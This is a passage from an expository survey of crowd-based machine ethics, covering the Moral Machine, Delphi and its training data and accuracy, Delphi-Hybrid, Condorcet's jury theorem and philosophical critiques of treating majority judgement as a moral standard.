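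The combined evidence is against letting a car's choices depend on people's gender, fitness or status, even if popular opinion is the standard. The evidence on age is less clear. About 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted equal treatment when they had that option, while answers given on the sliders favoured the young. The crowd's view of age seems to depend on how the question is asked, so a designer who wants to follow that view must first choose a question.

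### Certain deaths and uncertain ones

Another objection is that the dilemmas treat everything as certain, including who is a child and who will die. Awad and colleagues admit that this is technologically unrealistic, but say it was necessary to keep the project manageable. They also note that cars will more often have to divide up risks among people than choose between certain deaths.

The votes give little guidance on cases where the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a car can expose either a child to a 10 per cent risk of death or an adult to a 20 per cent risk. A designer could multiply the averaged model's scores by the probabilities, but no visitor voted for that rule. People might care more about avoiding the larger risk, or think that a car should never move danger from one person to another. The designer would have to choose the rule, as in the top-down systems that crowd-based agents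 were meant to replace.

Researchers have since put the same dilemmas to language models, but people cast all the human votes before driverless cars faced such choices in public. In the manuscript that *Nature* accepted, Awad and colleagues hoped their experiment would encourage governments to hold "inclusive public consultations". They also warned that preferences may well change once cars make these decisions and the victims have names. Both passages are missing from the published version.

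## 2018 to 2025: models trained on labelled moral judgements

Programs can use votes on set dilemmas to decide cases that researchers thought of in advance, such as car crashes and ties between kidney patients. To judge any everyday act, a program has to generalise from the cases in its data to new ones. The web-mining agents looked up each phrase separately, so they couldn't do this. Neural language models can generalise because they represent sentences with similar meanings by similar numbers.

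### Moral scores from sentence embeddings

Sophie Jentzsch, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues made an early attempt to use those numbers with the Moral Choice Machine, which they presented in 2019. It relies on a sentence encoder, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to turn any sentence into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how alike they are. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when the sentences have nothing to do with each other. The researchers put an act into a question and compared the question with two answers:

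score = cos(question, "Yes, I should") − cos(question, "No, I should not")

The final score was an average over several phrasings, such as "Should I ...?" and "Is it okay to ...?", each with its own pair of answers. In an example with invented numbers, "Should I kill people?" has a cosine of 0.30 with the "yes" answer and 0.42 with the "no" answer, so its score is −0.12 and the act counts as wrong. "Should I kill time?" has cosines of 0.38 and 0.33, so its score is +0.05 and the act counts as acceptable. The real system also separated these two cases, which a search for the word "kill" would not distinguish.

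The Moral Choice Machine still relies on text that people wrote for other reasons, with no labels for which acts are wrong. But it needs no emotion lexicon, and recall is not a problem because it gives every sentence a score, even when the encoder's training text contained almost nothing relevant. Those scores can therefore be poorly supported. A sentence may also be close to "No, I should not" for reasons other than disapproval, such as a generally gloomy subject. The researchers later trained versions on books and news from different centuries, and on the Bible and national constitutions, to show how the scores varied with the training text.

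Jiang and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that a bare act like killing or stealing may be simple to judge, and that context complicates the judgement. Killing a mosquito, for example, may be defensible. For examples with context, researchers turned to datasets in which people had judged more detailed cases.

### Who wrote the cases and who judged them

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Delphi*, combined five such datasets into a collection called the Commonsense Norm Bank.

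| Dataset | Who wrote the situations | Who judged them | What happened to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | Mostly Reddit users and people writing to the advice column Dear Abby | Crowdworkers | Most judgements have no second opinion |
| ETHICS (short scenarios) | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers | The researchers avoided divisive cases |
| Moral Stories | Crowdworkers | The same crowdworkers | None could arise |
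| Social Bias Inference Corpus | People posting online | Crowdworkers | Each post entered the Norm Bank with a single label |
| Scruples | Users of r/AmITheAsshole | Forum members and crowdworkers | The dataset keeps the split of opinion on each story |

Social Chemistry 101 is by far the largest of these datasets. It contains 104,000 one-sentence situations from the Dear Abby advice column, two Reddit forums and a set of short stories. Crowdworkers wrote 292,000 "rules of thumb" about these situations, each combining an action ("running the blender at 5am") with a judgement ("it's rude"). They also marked each rule for features such as how good or bad the action is, whether it is legal and how much cultural pressure surrounds it. The dataset has 365,000 sets of these marks. If every rule has at least one set, at most a quarter have more than one, so most rules were each marked by only one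 person.

ETHICS excludes divisive subjects, such as mercy killing and capital punishment, so that a model trained on it learns from cases where people mostly agree. For Moral Stories, each crowdworker received a rule from Social Chemistry and wrote a short story around it, with one action that follows the rule and one that breaks it. The first action counts as good and the second as bad because the worker wrote them that way, without a separate judge. The Social Bias Inference Corpus covers aspects of offensive remarks such as whether a post is rude, whether its writer meant to offend and which group it targets. For the Norm Bank, Jiang and colleagues turned each of these posts into the act of posting it, which counts as bad if the post has offensive or lewd implications.

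Of the five datasets, Scruples contains the most information about disagreement. It pairs 32,000 Reddit stories with 625,000 judgements, about twenty per story, and records how they divide. However, Jiang and colleagues left out the stories and used only a smaller part of Scruples, in which annotators choose the less ethical of two short actions. In 2025 the team set Scruples aside and focused on the other four datasets. A model trained on the Norm Bank therefore gets very little information about how much people disagree.

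### How Delphi learned from them

The Norm Bank presents its cases in three formats.

| Format | Number | Example | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 1,164,810 | Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags, when he has failed a big test and is frustrated | "It's fine" |
| Yes/no | 477,514 | It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend | "No, it's ok" |
| Relative | 28,296 | Going to bed earlier than my roommate, or not being honest to my parents about university | The first is more acceptable |

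The roughly 1.7 million training examples come from far fewer separate human judgements. Social Chemistry supplies almost nine-tenths of the examples from its 292,000 rules. The researchers made multiple examples from these rules by adding the original situation to an action, turning statements into questions, and varying the grammar, as in "eating pizza" and "ate pizza". For the yes/no format, they also used a program to reverse rules, so that "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" became "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind". These variations teach a model to ignore differences in wording without adding new opinions.

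Delphi began as T5-11B, a general language model from Google with 11 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A team that included three of Delphi's researchers had already trained it further on six sets of commonsense questions, producing a model called UNICORN. Jiang and colleagues started from UNICORN because moral judgements often depend on ordinary facts. To judge whether somebody may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, for example, a model needs information about live wires. The researchers then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours, adjusting its parameters at each step to make the recorded answers more probable.

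For a free-form question, Delphi produces a label (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase. "Discretionary" means that the choice is up to the individual. The results often respond sensibly to context:

- Mowing the lawn late at night is "rude", but "okay" if you live in the middle of nowhere.
- Ignoring a phone call from your parents is "rude", but "okay" if they abandoned you.
- Driving a friend to the airport is "good", but "bad" in a car you stole.
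- Cleaning a toilet with a wedding dress is "disgusting", but merely "unusual" if the dress is from a failed marriage.

This is a large advance on the web-mining agents, which would probably not have found a blog post about a wedding dress and a toilet. However, Delphi's label and phrase don't always agree. For wearing pyjamas to a pyjama party, it gave the phrase "it's expected" but the label "bad".

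The 2025 article by Jiang and colleagues tests Delphi's sensitivity to context more systematically, with 259 situations built by adding details to simpler ones. When a detail changed people's judgement, Delphi's answer always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5 per cent of cases it also moved by the right amount. Training examples with context seem to partly explain this sensitivity. A model trained on a mixture of simple acts ("speaking") and detailed ones ("speaking loudly in a library") reached 89.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.1 per cent for one trained on seven times as many simple acts.

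### What Delphi's accuracy means

The best-known comparison in the 2021 paper is between Delphi's 92.1 per cent and the 52.3 per cent of GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model of the time. These two figures measure different things. The first is the share of Delphi's phrases that human raters found plausible. The second is how often GPT-3, without any examples, picked the right side of a two-way split between bad acts and all others. Jiang and colleagues also report results that can be compared directly:

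| Test | Always the commonest label | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, 30 examples | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, discretionary or bad | 40.6% | 41.7% | 49.9% | 80.4% |
| Bad or not bad | 66.1% | 52.3% | 68.9% | 94.5% |
| Phrase plausible to human raters | – | – | 83.9% | 92.1% |
| Agree or disagree with a rule | 50.0% | 68.1% | 82.2% | 98.0% |
| More acceptable of two acts | 51.8% | 55.0% | 52.6% | 77.8% |

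The first column is the baseline that the web-mining tests lacked, and Delphi beats it easily. But its lead over GPT-3 depends heavily on the measure. With 30 examples, GPT-3 is about 26 points behind on the bad-or-not-bad labels and 8 points behind when people judge the phrases. Part of Delphi's lead on labels probably comes from familiarity with the datasets' conventions, such as where "discretionary" ends and "bad" begins, which people don't need to know to judge a phrase like "it's understandable".

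The 2025 article gives similar figures on 1,000 test examples. Delphi scored 92.8 per cent, while GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent without examples and 82.8 per cent with a few. The newer GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4 and 79.5 per cent without examples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training, even with efforts to align a model with human values, is not enough to predict people's moral judgements fully. The figures support this only weakly, because a few examples raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 points, to above GPT-4's score without examples. GPT-4 may therefore have lost many points because it was not shown what sort of answer the test required.

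Delphi reached 86.9 per cent accuracy with only 0.1 per cent of the training examples, or roughly 1,400. T5 and UNICORN had presumably already learned most of what the test requires from ordinary text and commonsense questions. Training on the full Norm Bank raised accuracy to 93.2 per cent, which eliminated nearly half of the remaining errors.

The raters who found Delphi's phrases plausible were Mechanical Turk workers voting in groups of three. Mechanical Turk workers had also written many of the judgements in the training data. A high score therefore means that Delphi predicts this crowd well, which was the aim, but the test would not detect a bias that the crowd shares.

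In 2021 the researchers also built a harder test of 2,160 questions from early users of their website and from crowdworkers asked for questions about morality. Delphi's score for plausible phrases fell to 80.6 per cent and GPT-3's, with 30 examples, to 75.8. The researchers scored the labels against Delphi's own answers, after correcting those that crowdworkers rejected. This favoured Delphi, because any acceptable answer it gave became the standard for GPT-3. It also meant that a handful of experts decided what was right when the crowd rejected Delphi's answer.

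### Ask Delphi

Jiang and colleagues put Delphi on a public website, Ask Delphi, where anyone could type an act or question and see its judgement. Visitors could agree or disagree with each answer and leave comments. The researchers wanted this feedback because people from different backgrounds might react differently to the same judgement. The website also exposed Delphi to criticism, including from Zeerak Talat and colleagues, who argued with Jiang's team over whether such a system can be purely descriptive.

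Some failures are to be expected when a model learns from examples. In 2021, Delphi output "rude" for running a blender at 3 am and for running one at 3 pm. Social Chemistry contains a rule about blenders at 5 am, and Delphi may have learned to associate blenders with rudeness without learning enough about the time. It also misjudged stealing in sports where the rules allow it, and greeting someone in Korea with a kiss on the cheek.

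Delphi had more trouble judging unlawful acts. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* (2021) gives an example, quoting the researchers as saying that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. The magazine adds that people might overlook running a red light in an emergency or stealing money to feed hungry children. These harder cases resemble the stolen car and the woman in labour. A model that has learned that reasons can excuse an offence also has to learn which reasons are good enough, and "in a hurry" and "in an emergency" are close in meaning. Crowdworkers' short phrases include a verdict but rarely explain why one reason might excuse the offence and the other would not.

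Delphi's worst errors concerned genocide and social groups. The researchers reported that it made mistakes people rarely make on inputs such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Such sentences are rare in a collection about everyday matters such as roommates and phone calls, because people seldom ask advice columns about genocide. Delphi also gave wrong answers to inputs such as "black people walking towards you at night".

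The team used the website's records to train a revised model, Delphi+. They selected 78,131 questions, including about 13,000 on gender, 16,000 on race and 30,000 on other identities. At least three annotators saw each question with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. They may have let some doubtful answers stand, since accepting a judgement is easier than replacing it. Jiang and colleagues describe the extra data as an approximation to top-down guidance. The researchers chose the subjects, though a crowd still supplied the judgements.

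### A test against human rights

In 2021 the researchers checked Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, using 44 situations. Discover Magazine reports that Delphi gave the expected answers for people of all genders and sexual orientations and for almost all races, religions and nationalities, but failed on some stigmas, such as "blind people are not expected to raise children".

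The 2025 version of the test is much larger, with 8,094 sentences. Jiang and colleagues wrote 38 templates for rights, such as "... have the right to equal pay", and filled each with 213 identities, from "women" to "people from North Korea". They assumed that everybody has every right in the Declaration, so they counted any disagreement from the model as an error. They then repeated the test with "should have the right" in place of "have the right".

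| | "Have the right" | "Should have the right" |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 1.3% errors | 0.2% errors |
| Delphi+ | 0.7% errors | 0.1% errors |

Delphi's error rate of 1.3 per cent amounts to about 105 sentences, spread unevenly across identities. The rate was 6.07 per cent for identities defined by wealth or class, such as "poor people" and "homeless people", and zero for gender and sexual orientation. Delphi also made a few errors about privileged groups, including wealthy and beautiful people. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because writers seldom mention such privileges except to criticise them.

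Adding "should" to statements such as "Homeless people have the right to own property" removes about five-sixths of Delphi's errors. It also makes the statements much less ambiguous. Without "should", this one can be read as a claim about the law, about how the world actually treats homeless people, or about what they are owed. A model that disagrees with it might be accurately describing how homeless people are treated. The researchers take the drop in errors as evidence that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. It may equally have learned that sentences saying people should have rights are usually true, which is much easier to learn.

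The test also measures Delphi against the Declaration rather than the crowd's judgements. If most annotators had denied homeless people some right, a prediction that matched their view would have been correct as descriptive ethics but wrong according to the Declaration. The researchers side with the Declaration, so here they treat popular judgement as something to correct.

### Combining Delphi with explicit rules

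The 2025 article defends this combination of standards with the work of the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed studying people's judgements of many cases to find the principles behind them, and Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of this procedure. Rawls later argued that ethics has to "work from both ends", so that principles of justice can correct common judgements as well as the reverse. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium. The researchers built a second system, Delphi-Hybrid, to show how a machine might begin to do it. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", it goes through four steps:

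1. It splits the sentence into parts ("shooting a bear", "save your child") and uses GPT-3 to produce paraphrases.
2. It collects Delphi's judgement of the sentence, each part and each paraphrase. It also applies rules drawn from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain".
3. It links every pair of judgements that contradict each other.
4. It chooses which judgements to keep, and takes a majority vote among them.

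The program applies Gert's rules by having another model list the act's likely causes and effects, then counting the words in that list that relate to topics such as killing and pain. The researchers picked these words themselves, much as Rzepka and Araki had compiled their consequence lexicon, but this program searches a model's output instead of blogs.

The fourth step looks for the selection that maximises

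Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the program keeps judgement *i* and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the judgement's weight. For each contradictory pair, xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the program drops at least one of the two. The total therefore rises with each judgement kept and each contradiction removed. The weight is 3 for Delphi's judgements of the whole sentence and its paraphrases, and 1 for its judgements of the parts and for the results of the rules.

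Suppose that Delphi's answer to "performing genocide if it creates jobs" is "okay", but that it is wrong under four rules. Keeping all five judgements scores 7, with 3 points for Delphi's answer and 1 for each rule. Dropping the four rules also scores 7, with 3 points for Delphi's answer and 4 for the contradictions removed. Dropping Delphi's answer scores 8, with 4 points for the rules and 4 for the contradictions removed, so the program drops it and the verdict is "wrong". With only three rules against Delphi's answer, all three options would tie at 6. If Delphi also made the same mistake on one paraphrase, it would take seven rules to make dropping both answers the best choice.

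Delphi-Hybrid thus weighs its rules together with Delphi's answers, and enough mistaken answers can outweigh the rules. This makes the rules weaker than ordinary constraints, such as the flat ban on theft in a rule-based machine. The system is more flexible as a result, because "do not kill" does not automatically condemn a parent who shoots a bear, but the rule also does not reliably rule out genocide.

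Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 per cent more accurate than Delphi on a set of morally extreme questions from the website, but 2.0 per cent less accurate on the Norm Bank. The correct answers to the extreme questions again came from a vote, this time among five annotators, though the researchers reported unanimous and disputed cases separately. They say they chose Gert's rules to show that the method works and don't endorse them over other sets. Anyone using the system in practice would have to choose a set of rules, and would face the disagreement among moral theories that bottom-up methods were supposed to avoid.

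### Delphi's own moral outlook

In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Kathleen Fraser and colleagues looked for a consistent principle in the answers of Delphi, a model that had learned from examples. They gave it standard questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's morality, including one from the research of Haidt and others that measures how much weight people give to concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. Despite some inconsistencies, Delphi's answers tended to mirror the principles associated with the demographic groups that had labelled its data.

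This is roughly what successful training should produce, since Delphi's task was to predict those people's judgements. But it is a reason not to read "it's wrong" on the website as the view of people in general. Jiang and colleagues make a similar admission about culture. Delphi correctly distinguishes France, where kissing on the cheek is a normal greeting, from Vietnam, where it is rude. But it answered "it is normal" about eating with the left hand in India, although many people there consider it unclean.

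Users may not notice such limits. In *Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot* (2023), participants questioned Delphi, presented as either a humanlike robot or a web page, to assess its moral competence and trustworthiness. (The paper's subtitle calls the system "GPT-3 enabled", although Delphi is built on T5.) They rated both versions highly on both qualities, but criticised the lack of reasons for its judgements and had little intention of relying on it in future. Their reluctance seems sensible, because without reasons a user can't tell whether Delphi's answer about a red light depends on the emergency or on incidental wording. Delphi-Hybrid would help a little, because a user could trace its verdict to particular rules and sub-judgements.

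General-purpose chatbots have since overtaken Delphi in this respect, because they can give reasons for their advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025) found that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's. That result can't be compared with Delphi's 92.8 per cent, because people can rate advice highly even when it differs from their own judgement. The newest model in the Norm Bank comparison is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced several times, so Delphi's 13-point lead doesn't show how it compares with current models. GPT-4, which had no special moral training, already matched the crowd's labels in about four cases out of five.

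## 2017 to now: whether majority judgement can be a moral standard

A model that always matched the crowd's labels would be only as good a moral guide as the crowd. Early supporters of aggregation mostly recommended it on practical grounds, since nobody could write all the rules by hand. By 2017, some of them were claiming that a crowd's verdict might be morally better than an individual's, and critics were asking how anyone could know this.

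### What a majority has in its favour

If engineers or philosophers write the standard for a machine that makes moral choices, a few unelected people decide for everyone the machine affects. Ariel Procaccia, who worked on the voting system for driverless cars, defends aggregating people's judgements as a form of democracy. In The Outline's *What would the average human do?*, he concedes that people can make decisions he disagrees with, but says that "overall democracy works".

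Vincent Conitzer and colleagues at Duke University suggested that combining many people's moral views "may result in a morally better system than that of any individual human", as quoted in The Outline. A natural reason to think so is that many moral mistakes come from personal circumstances. One person might be too harsh on thieves because she was burgled, and another too lenient because his brother is in prison. If such mistakes point in different directions, they cancel out. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) outlines a machine-learning approach of this kind, in which a program learns to classify acts as right or wrong from features such as harm, fairness and loyalty. The program could also be more consistent than the people it learns from, because mood would not affect how much weight it gives to harm.

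Rzepka and Araki had a similar hope in 2014. They argued that most people have seen little outside their own surroundings, and that sensational news makes exceptions look normal. They thought a machine that could draw on millions of experiences, without leaving out the inconvenient ones, could become a better judge than a human. They added that most people are usually ethically correct when they judge others, even if they are wrong about why.

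The qualifier "when they judge others" makes this claim more plausible. Iyad Rahwan, one of the Moral Machine's creators, had found that most people approve of driverless cars that sacrifice their own passengers to save others, but would prefer not to ride in one. People judging a stranger's car aren't risking their own lives, so their answers are probably more impartial than their choices as buyers.

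### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the idea that errors cancel an exact form in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which is right, and an odd number of people, *n*, vote on it. Each has the same probability *p* of choosing the right answer, and no vote depends on another. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

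summed over every *k* from (n + 1)/2 to *n*. Each term is the probability that exactly *k* people are right. With three voters and *p* = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time.

| Voters | Majority right if *p* = 0.6 | Majority right if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
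| 101 | 98% | 2% |

As the crowd grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 if *p*, each voter's chance of being right, is above one-half, and 0 if it is below. With *p* = 0.51, a majority of 10,001 people is right about 98 per cent of the time, and with *p* = 0.49 it is wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

For moral questions, nobody knows which column of the table applies. Researchers can estimate *p* for a general-knowledge quiz by marking the answers, but they have no answer key for ethics. The claim that most people judge others correctly means that *p* is above one-half. Rzepka and Araki's tests could not confirm this, because they compared the agent with human raters, who are another crowd. The value of *p* probably also varies by question. It may be high for kicking dogs and low for practices that benefit most of the voters.

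It is also doubtful that people judge independently of one another, since they pick up moral views from the same parents, schools, religions and newspapers. Suppose that each voter is right with probability 0.675 on four-fifths of questions, but that a prejudice they all share reduces this to 0.3 on the other fifth. The average is still 0.6, but a majority of 101 voters will be right about 80 per cent of the time instead of 98, and a crowd of a million would do no better. Rzepka and Araki had their program act only when more than two-thirds of people agreed, which protects against close votes but not against shared prejudice. On the questions affected by the prejudice, more than two-thirds of the 101 voters would agree on the wrong answer about three-quarters of the time.

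Finally, the theorem requires a right answer that exists before anybody votes. Moral realists believe that ethics has such answers, so they can treat a majority as evidence, though of unknown quality. Some relativists hold that "wrong" means "condemned by this society". On their view the majority can't be mistaken, so they don't need the theorem. Others think that moral judgements express attitudes and don't state facts, in which case *p* doesn't measure anything.

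A compromise is to define the right answer as the one people would give if they were well informed and had nothing to gain. Then *p* is the probability that someone's quick judgement matches that answer. This definition makes the theorem usable, but it also gives a reason to let people think and talk before they vote.

### From what people judge to what is right

The philosopher David Hume is usually credited with pointing out that facts about what *is* the case don't imply what *ought* to be without a further premise. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, makes a similar objection in The Outline. He says that learning from a crowd makes an AI ethical or unethical in the same way that large numbers of people are.

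In *Moral Coppélia*, Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues consider Rzepka and Araki's method useful for simulating and describing human behaviour, but question whether it can produce exemplary behaviour, because average human behaviour includes misbehaviour. Their own program weighs four principles of medical ethics, giving patients' autonomy the most weight and justice the least. They report that it can reproduce the verdicts of medical ethicists and judges. But this test still measures agreement with people's judgements, though the people are a small, educated group instead of a large crowd.

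Rzepka and Araki prefer to use people's reactions rather than their conduct. This partly answers the point about misbehaviour, since a blogger who cheats on his taxes may still be angry about tax cheats. But even with a perfect record of what people condemn, concluding that an act is wrong would still require the premise that what most people condemn is wrong.

A political reply avoids that premise. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair, through a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. This reply has its own normative premise, that people should have an equal say over machines that affect them. But people who disagree about much else can accept that premise, and it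 doesn't imply that the majority is right, just as a voter who loses an election can obey the new law and still call it unjust.

### Majorities that were wrong

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue from history against using majority judgement as a moral standard. Institutions justified slavery in the nineteenth century, and hostility to gay people was normal in the twentieth. They quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief almost nobody in one age could escape may seem "so palpable an absurdity" to a later age that people wonder how anyone held it. They also cite research showing that prejudice against Roma people is a majority view in some parts of Europe today. A model trained on judgements from those places could learn the prejudice as common sense.

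One reply is that the crowd that accepted slavery didn't include everyone. Enslaved people vastly outnumbered free people in eighteenth-century Jamaica, so most people on the island would presumably have opposed slavery. This is a good argument for asking more people, but it doesn't help the Roma, who are a minority in every European country and would be outvoted even if everyone were counted.

Another reply is that experts have no better record than crowds. Aristotle, whose definition of the good Komuda and colleagues adopted for their agent, defended slavery. History therefore counts against any standard fixed at one date, including a philosopher's, but researchers can at least survey the crowd again. Jiang and colleagues accept that morality changes and call for continuous work with people from many cultures.

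Repeated surveys would keep a model up to date with public opinion, but someone has to change people's minds first. Talat and colleagues argue that societies revise their ethics through disagreement. A crowd-based model in 1750 would have output "it's okay" for owning slaves, and an early abolitionist could not have argued with it. If many people had relied on it, abolition might have taken longer.

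### When other people bear the cost

A majority vote gives the same weight to people with a lot at stake as to people with little. Verdiesen, Dignum and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Measuring Moral Acceptability in E-deliberation*, give the example of Colombia's 2016 referendum on a peace agreement. Rural voters, who had suffered most from the guerrilla war, supported the agreement, but city voters, who had suffered much less, defeated it.

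The driverless-car program has a similar problem. Procaccia told The Outline that if the car must kill either a homeless person or someone who is not homeless, it will kill the homeless person. Homeless people were probably rare among the website's visitors, so almost everyone who voted on these cases did so at no risk to themselves.

Procaccia's defence of democracy is weaker here, because real democracies do not decide everything by majority. They also have constitutional rights and courts, which the averaged voter lacks. A designer could add similar protections, such as the top-down constraints Jiang and colleagues recommend to counter a crowd's biases. Such a constraint is useful only if it can overrule the crowd, so its authority can't come from the crowd's verdict on the same case.

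### Many reasons, one verdict

Combining judgements can also produce a position that makes no sense as a whole. Suppose three people agree that stealing a car is acceptable only if there is a real emergency and no other way to reach the hospital. They disagree about the facts:

| | Real emergency? | No other way? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
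| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A designer can avoid it by having people vote only on the conditions or only on the conclusion, but here the two methods lead to opposite verdicts.

People often agree on a moral verdict for incompatible reasons, as believers and atheists do about murder. But they may disagree about a new case, such as helping a dying patient to end her life, and their shared opposition to murder does not show what a machine should do in that case.

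Talat and colleagues add that Delphi's data mix several kinds of judgement under one label. Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is health advice. It outputs "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee as a Mormon and for drinking coffee while pregnant, although the first answer presumably reflects a religious rule and the second a medical concern. Jiang and colleagues defend the mixture by citing moral psychologists who find no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. That is a fair reason to study both, but users still need to know whether "bad" means unhealthy or immoral.

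A verdict that comes without reasons is also hard to challenge. Talat and colleagues mention the European Union's data protection law, which gives people some rights to contest automated decisions. Someone who loses out because of a moral prediction inside a larger system would struggle to contest it on moral grounds, because the system contains no moral principle they could dispute. Rzepka and Araki planned to have their agent retrieve the sentences that come before the mention of an act as possible reasons for it, and use them to explain its judgement when necessary. This would help users detect errors, such as the use of a sentence about pets. But explaining how the program reached "bad" from a set of blog posts does not show that the act is bad.

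*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) proposes giving machines more capacity to reason about moral problems instead of relying on direct imitation of human judgements. It defines a problem's breadth as how many beings matter, and its depth as how much inference it takes to work out how those beings affect one another. An agent with limited resources has to trade one for the other. On this view, ethical theories are efficient strategies for different kinds of problem and do not compete to be the moral truth. The proposal would address the lack of reasoning in a copied verdict, but somebody would still have to decide which beings matter, and people disagree about that too.

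### The dispute over Delphi

Delphi attracted all these objections because its website gave a judgement on anything a visitor typed. Jiang and colleagues called it a model of descriptive ethics in 2021. Talat and colleagues reply that a descriptive study surveys a population and reports what it finds, whereas Delphi outputs judgements such as "it's wrong". They add that researchers would have to justify any new descriptive method by comparing it with surveys, ethnographies and experiments. They argue that a moral judgement ranks some states of the world above others, so a system that produces one for any situation is prescribing, whatever its makers intend. They also object to the 2021 paper's description of its data as a "moral textbook" for machines, on the grounds that descriptive models neither need textbooks nor make decisions.

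They argue more broadly that ethics is a continuing social process in which people form and revise norms through debate, dissent and negotiation, and that averaging existing judgements leaves this process out. They consider it a category error to treat morality like the weight of an ox, which has a single answer that anyone can verify. They describe deriving a normative model from existing judgements as "populism without democracy", because it appeals to a majority but gives nobody a chance to take part or object. Responsibility also becomes unclear, because the crowdworkers neither control nor know about the new judgements that Delphi produces from theirs, and no individual holds the resulting "common sense" or answers for it.

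They conclude that such models are unsafe however accurate they are. They suggest that researchers instead build specific safeguards into machines and leave moral decisions to humans, much as a seat belt protects people without any grasp of ethics. This is sensible advice for many machines, but it is not always enough. To design a safeguard for the robot vacuum cleaner and the sleeping baby, somebody first has to anticipate what people will mind.

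The argument about prescription is right about the form of Delphi's answers, but it doesn't rule out a descriptive model. An anthropologist can report that eating with the left hand is rude in some country without endorsing the rule. If Delphi had output "most American crowdworkers would call this wrong", its answers would have been much more clearly descriptive. But its training data contain too little information about disagreement to support a precise percentage.

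Talat and colleagues call discrimination against Roma people unethical even where most people approve of it, so they accept that a majority can be mistaken. A moral realist could therefore still treat a majority's judgement as weak evidence, but could not use Galton's result with the ox to show how reliable it is.

The 2025 article by Jiang and colleagues responds to much of this criticism by making more modest claims. It presents Delphi as an experiment in predicting the judgements of participants in the United States, and releases the data without necessarily endorsing those judgements. It says that Delphi is certainly not ready to guide people's daily decisions, and leaves "theorists and society at large" to decide whether a better system might one day give direct advice. It also acknowledges how narrow the group of annotators was, after *A Word on Machine Ethics* had counted 16 uses of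 "diverse" in the 2021 paper and found no evidence that the annotators were diverse.

Jiang and colleagues also appeal to Rawls's 1951 procedure, on which they modelled their own. They note that he never carried it out, that cognitive scientists began small laboratory versions some fifty years later, and that studies have found philosophical intuitions surprisingly stable across demographic groups. These points support using crowd data in moral inquiry, but Delphi's training data lacked two restrictions that Rawls set in his 1951 paper. He accepted only the judgements of competent judges, who are informed, reasonable and sympathetic, and only those judgements they had considered carefully with nothing to gain.

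The researchers also concede that Delphi does not complete both halves of Rawls's later method, reflective equilibrium. Rawls's work therefore supports using crowd judgements as a starting point, which Talat and colleagues could probably accept, but not as final verdicts.

The descriptive defence is least convincing when researchers use Delphi to guide other programs. Jiang and colleagues report that others have used it to steer game-playing agents away from harmful actions. In their own experiment, they used Delphi to choose the most morally positive of several candidate sentences as another model wrote a story. Human raters scored these stories 12.1 to 30.5 per cent higher for social and moral qualities than those from the strongest alternatives. These uses may well be beneficial, but a program that selects sentences or actions by Delphi's scores is using the crowd's judgement as a standard.

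### Three choices before any counting

Even people who accept the crowd as a standard have to decide what its verdict is. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that designers must first choose whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers can't leave these choices to the crowd, because to consult it they would already have to decide whom to ask, how to ask them and how to count the answers.

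The choice of whose views to count can determine the outcome. Rzepka and Araki observe that some groups saw Osama bin Laden as a hero while others wanted him killed, so a program's judgement of him would depend on whose texts it searched. Young children, animals and future generations can't vote, although a machine's decisions may affect them.

Designers who measure people's moral views have to choose which kind of response counts as a person's view. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when they read them as text than when they acted them out in virtual reality. The written answers may be more considered, while the actions may be closer to what people would really do, and the experiment can't show which a machine should follow.

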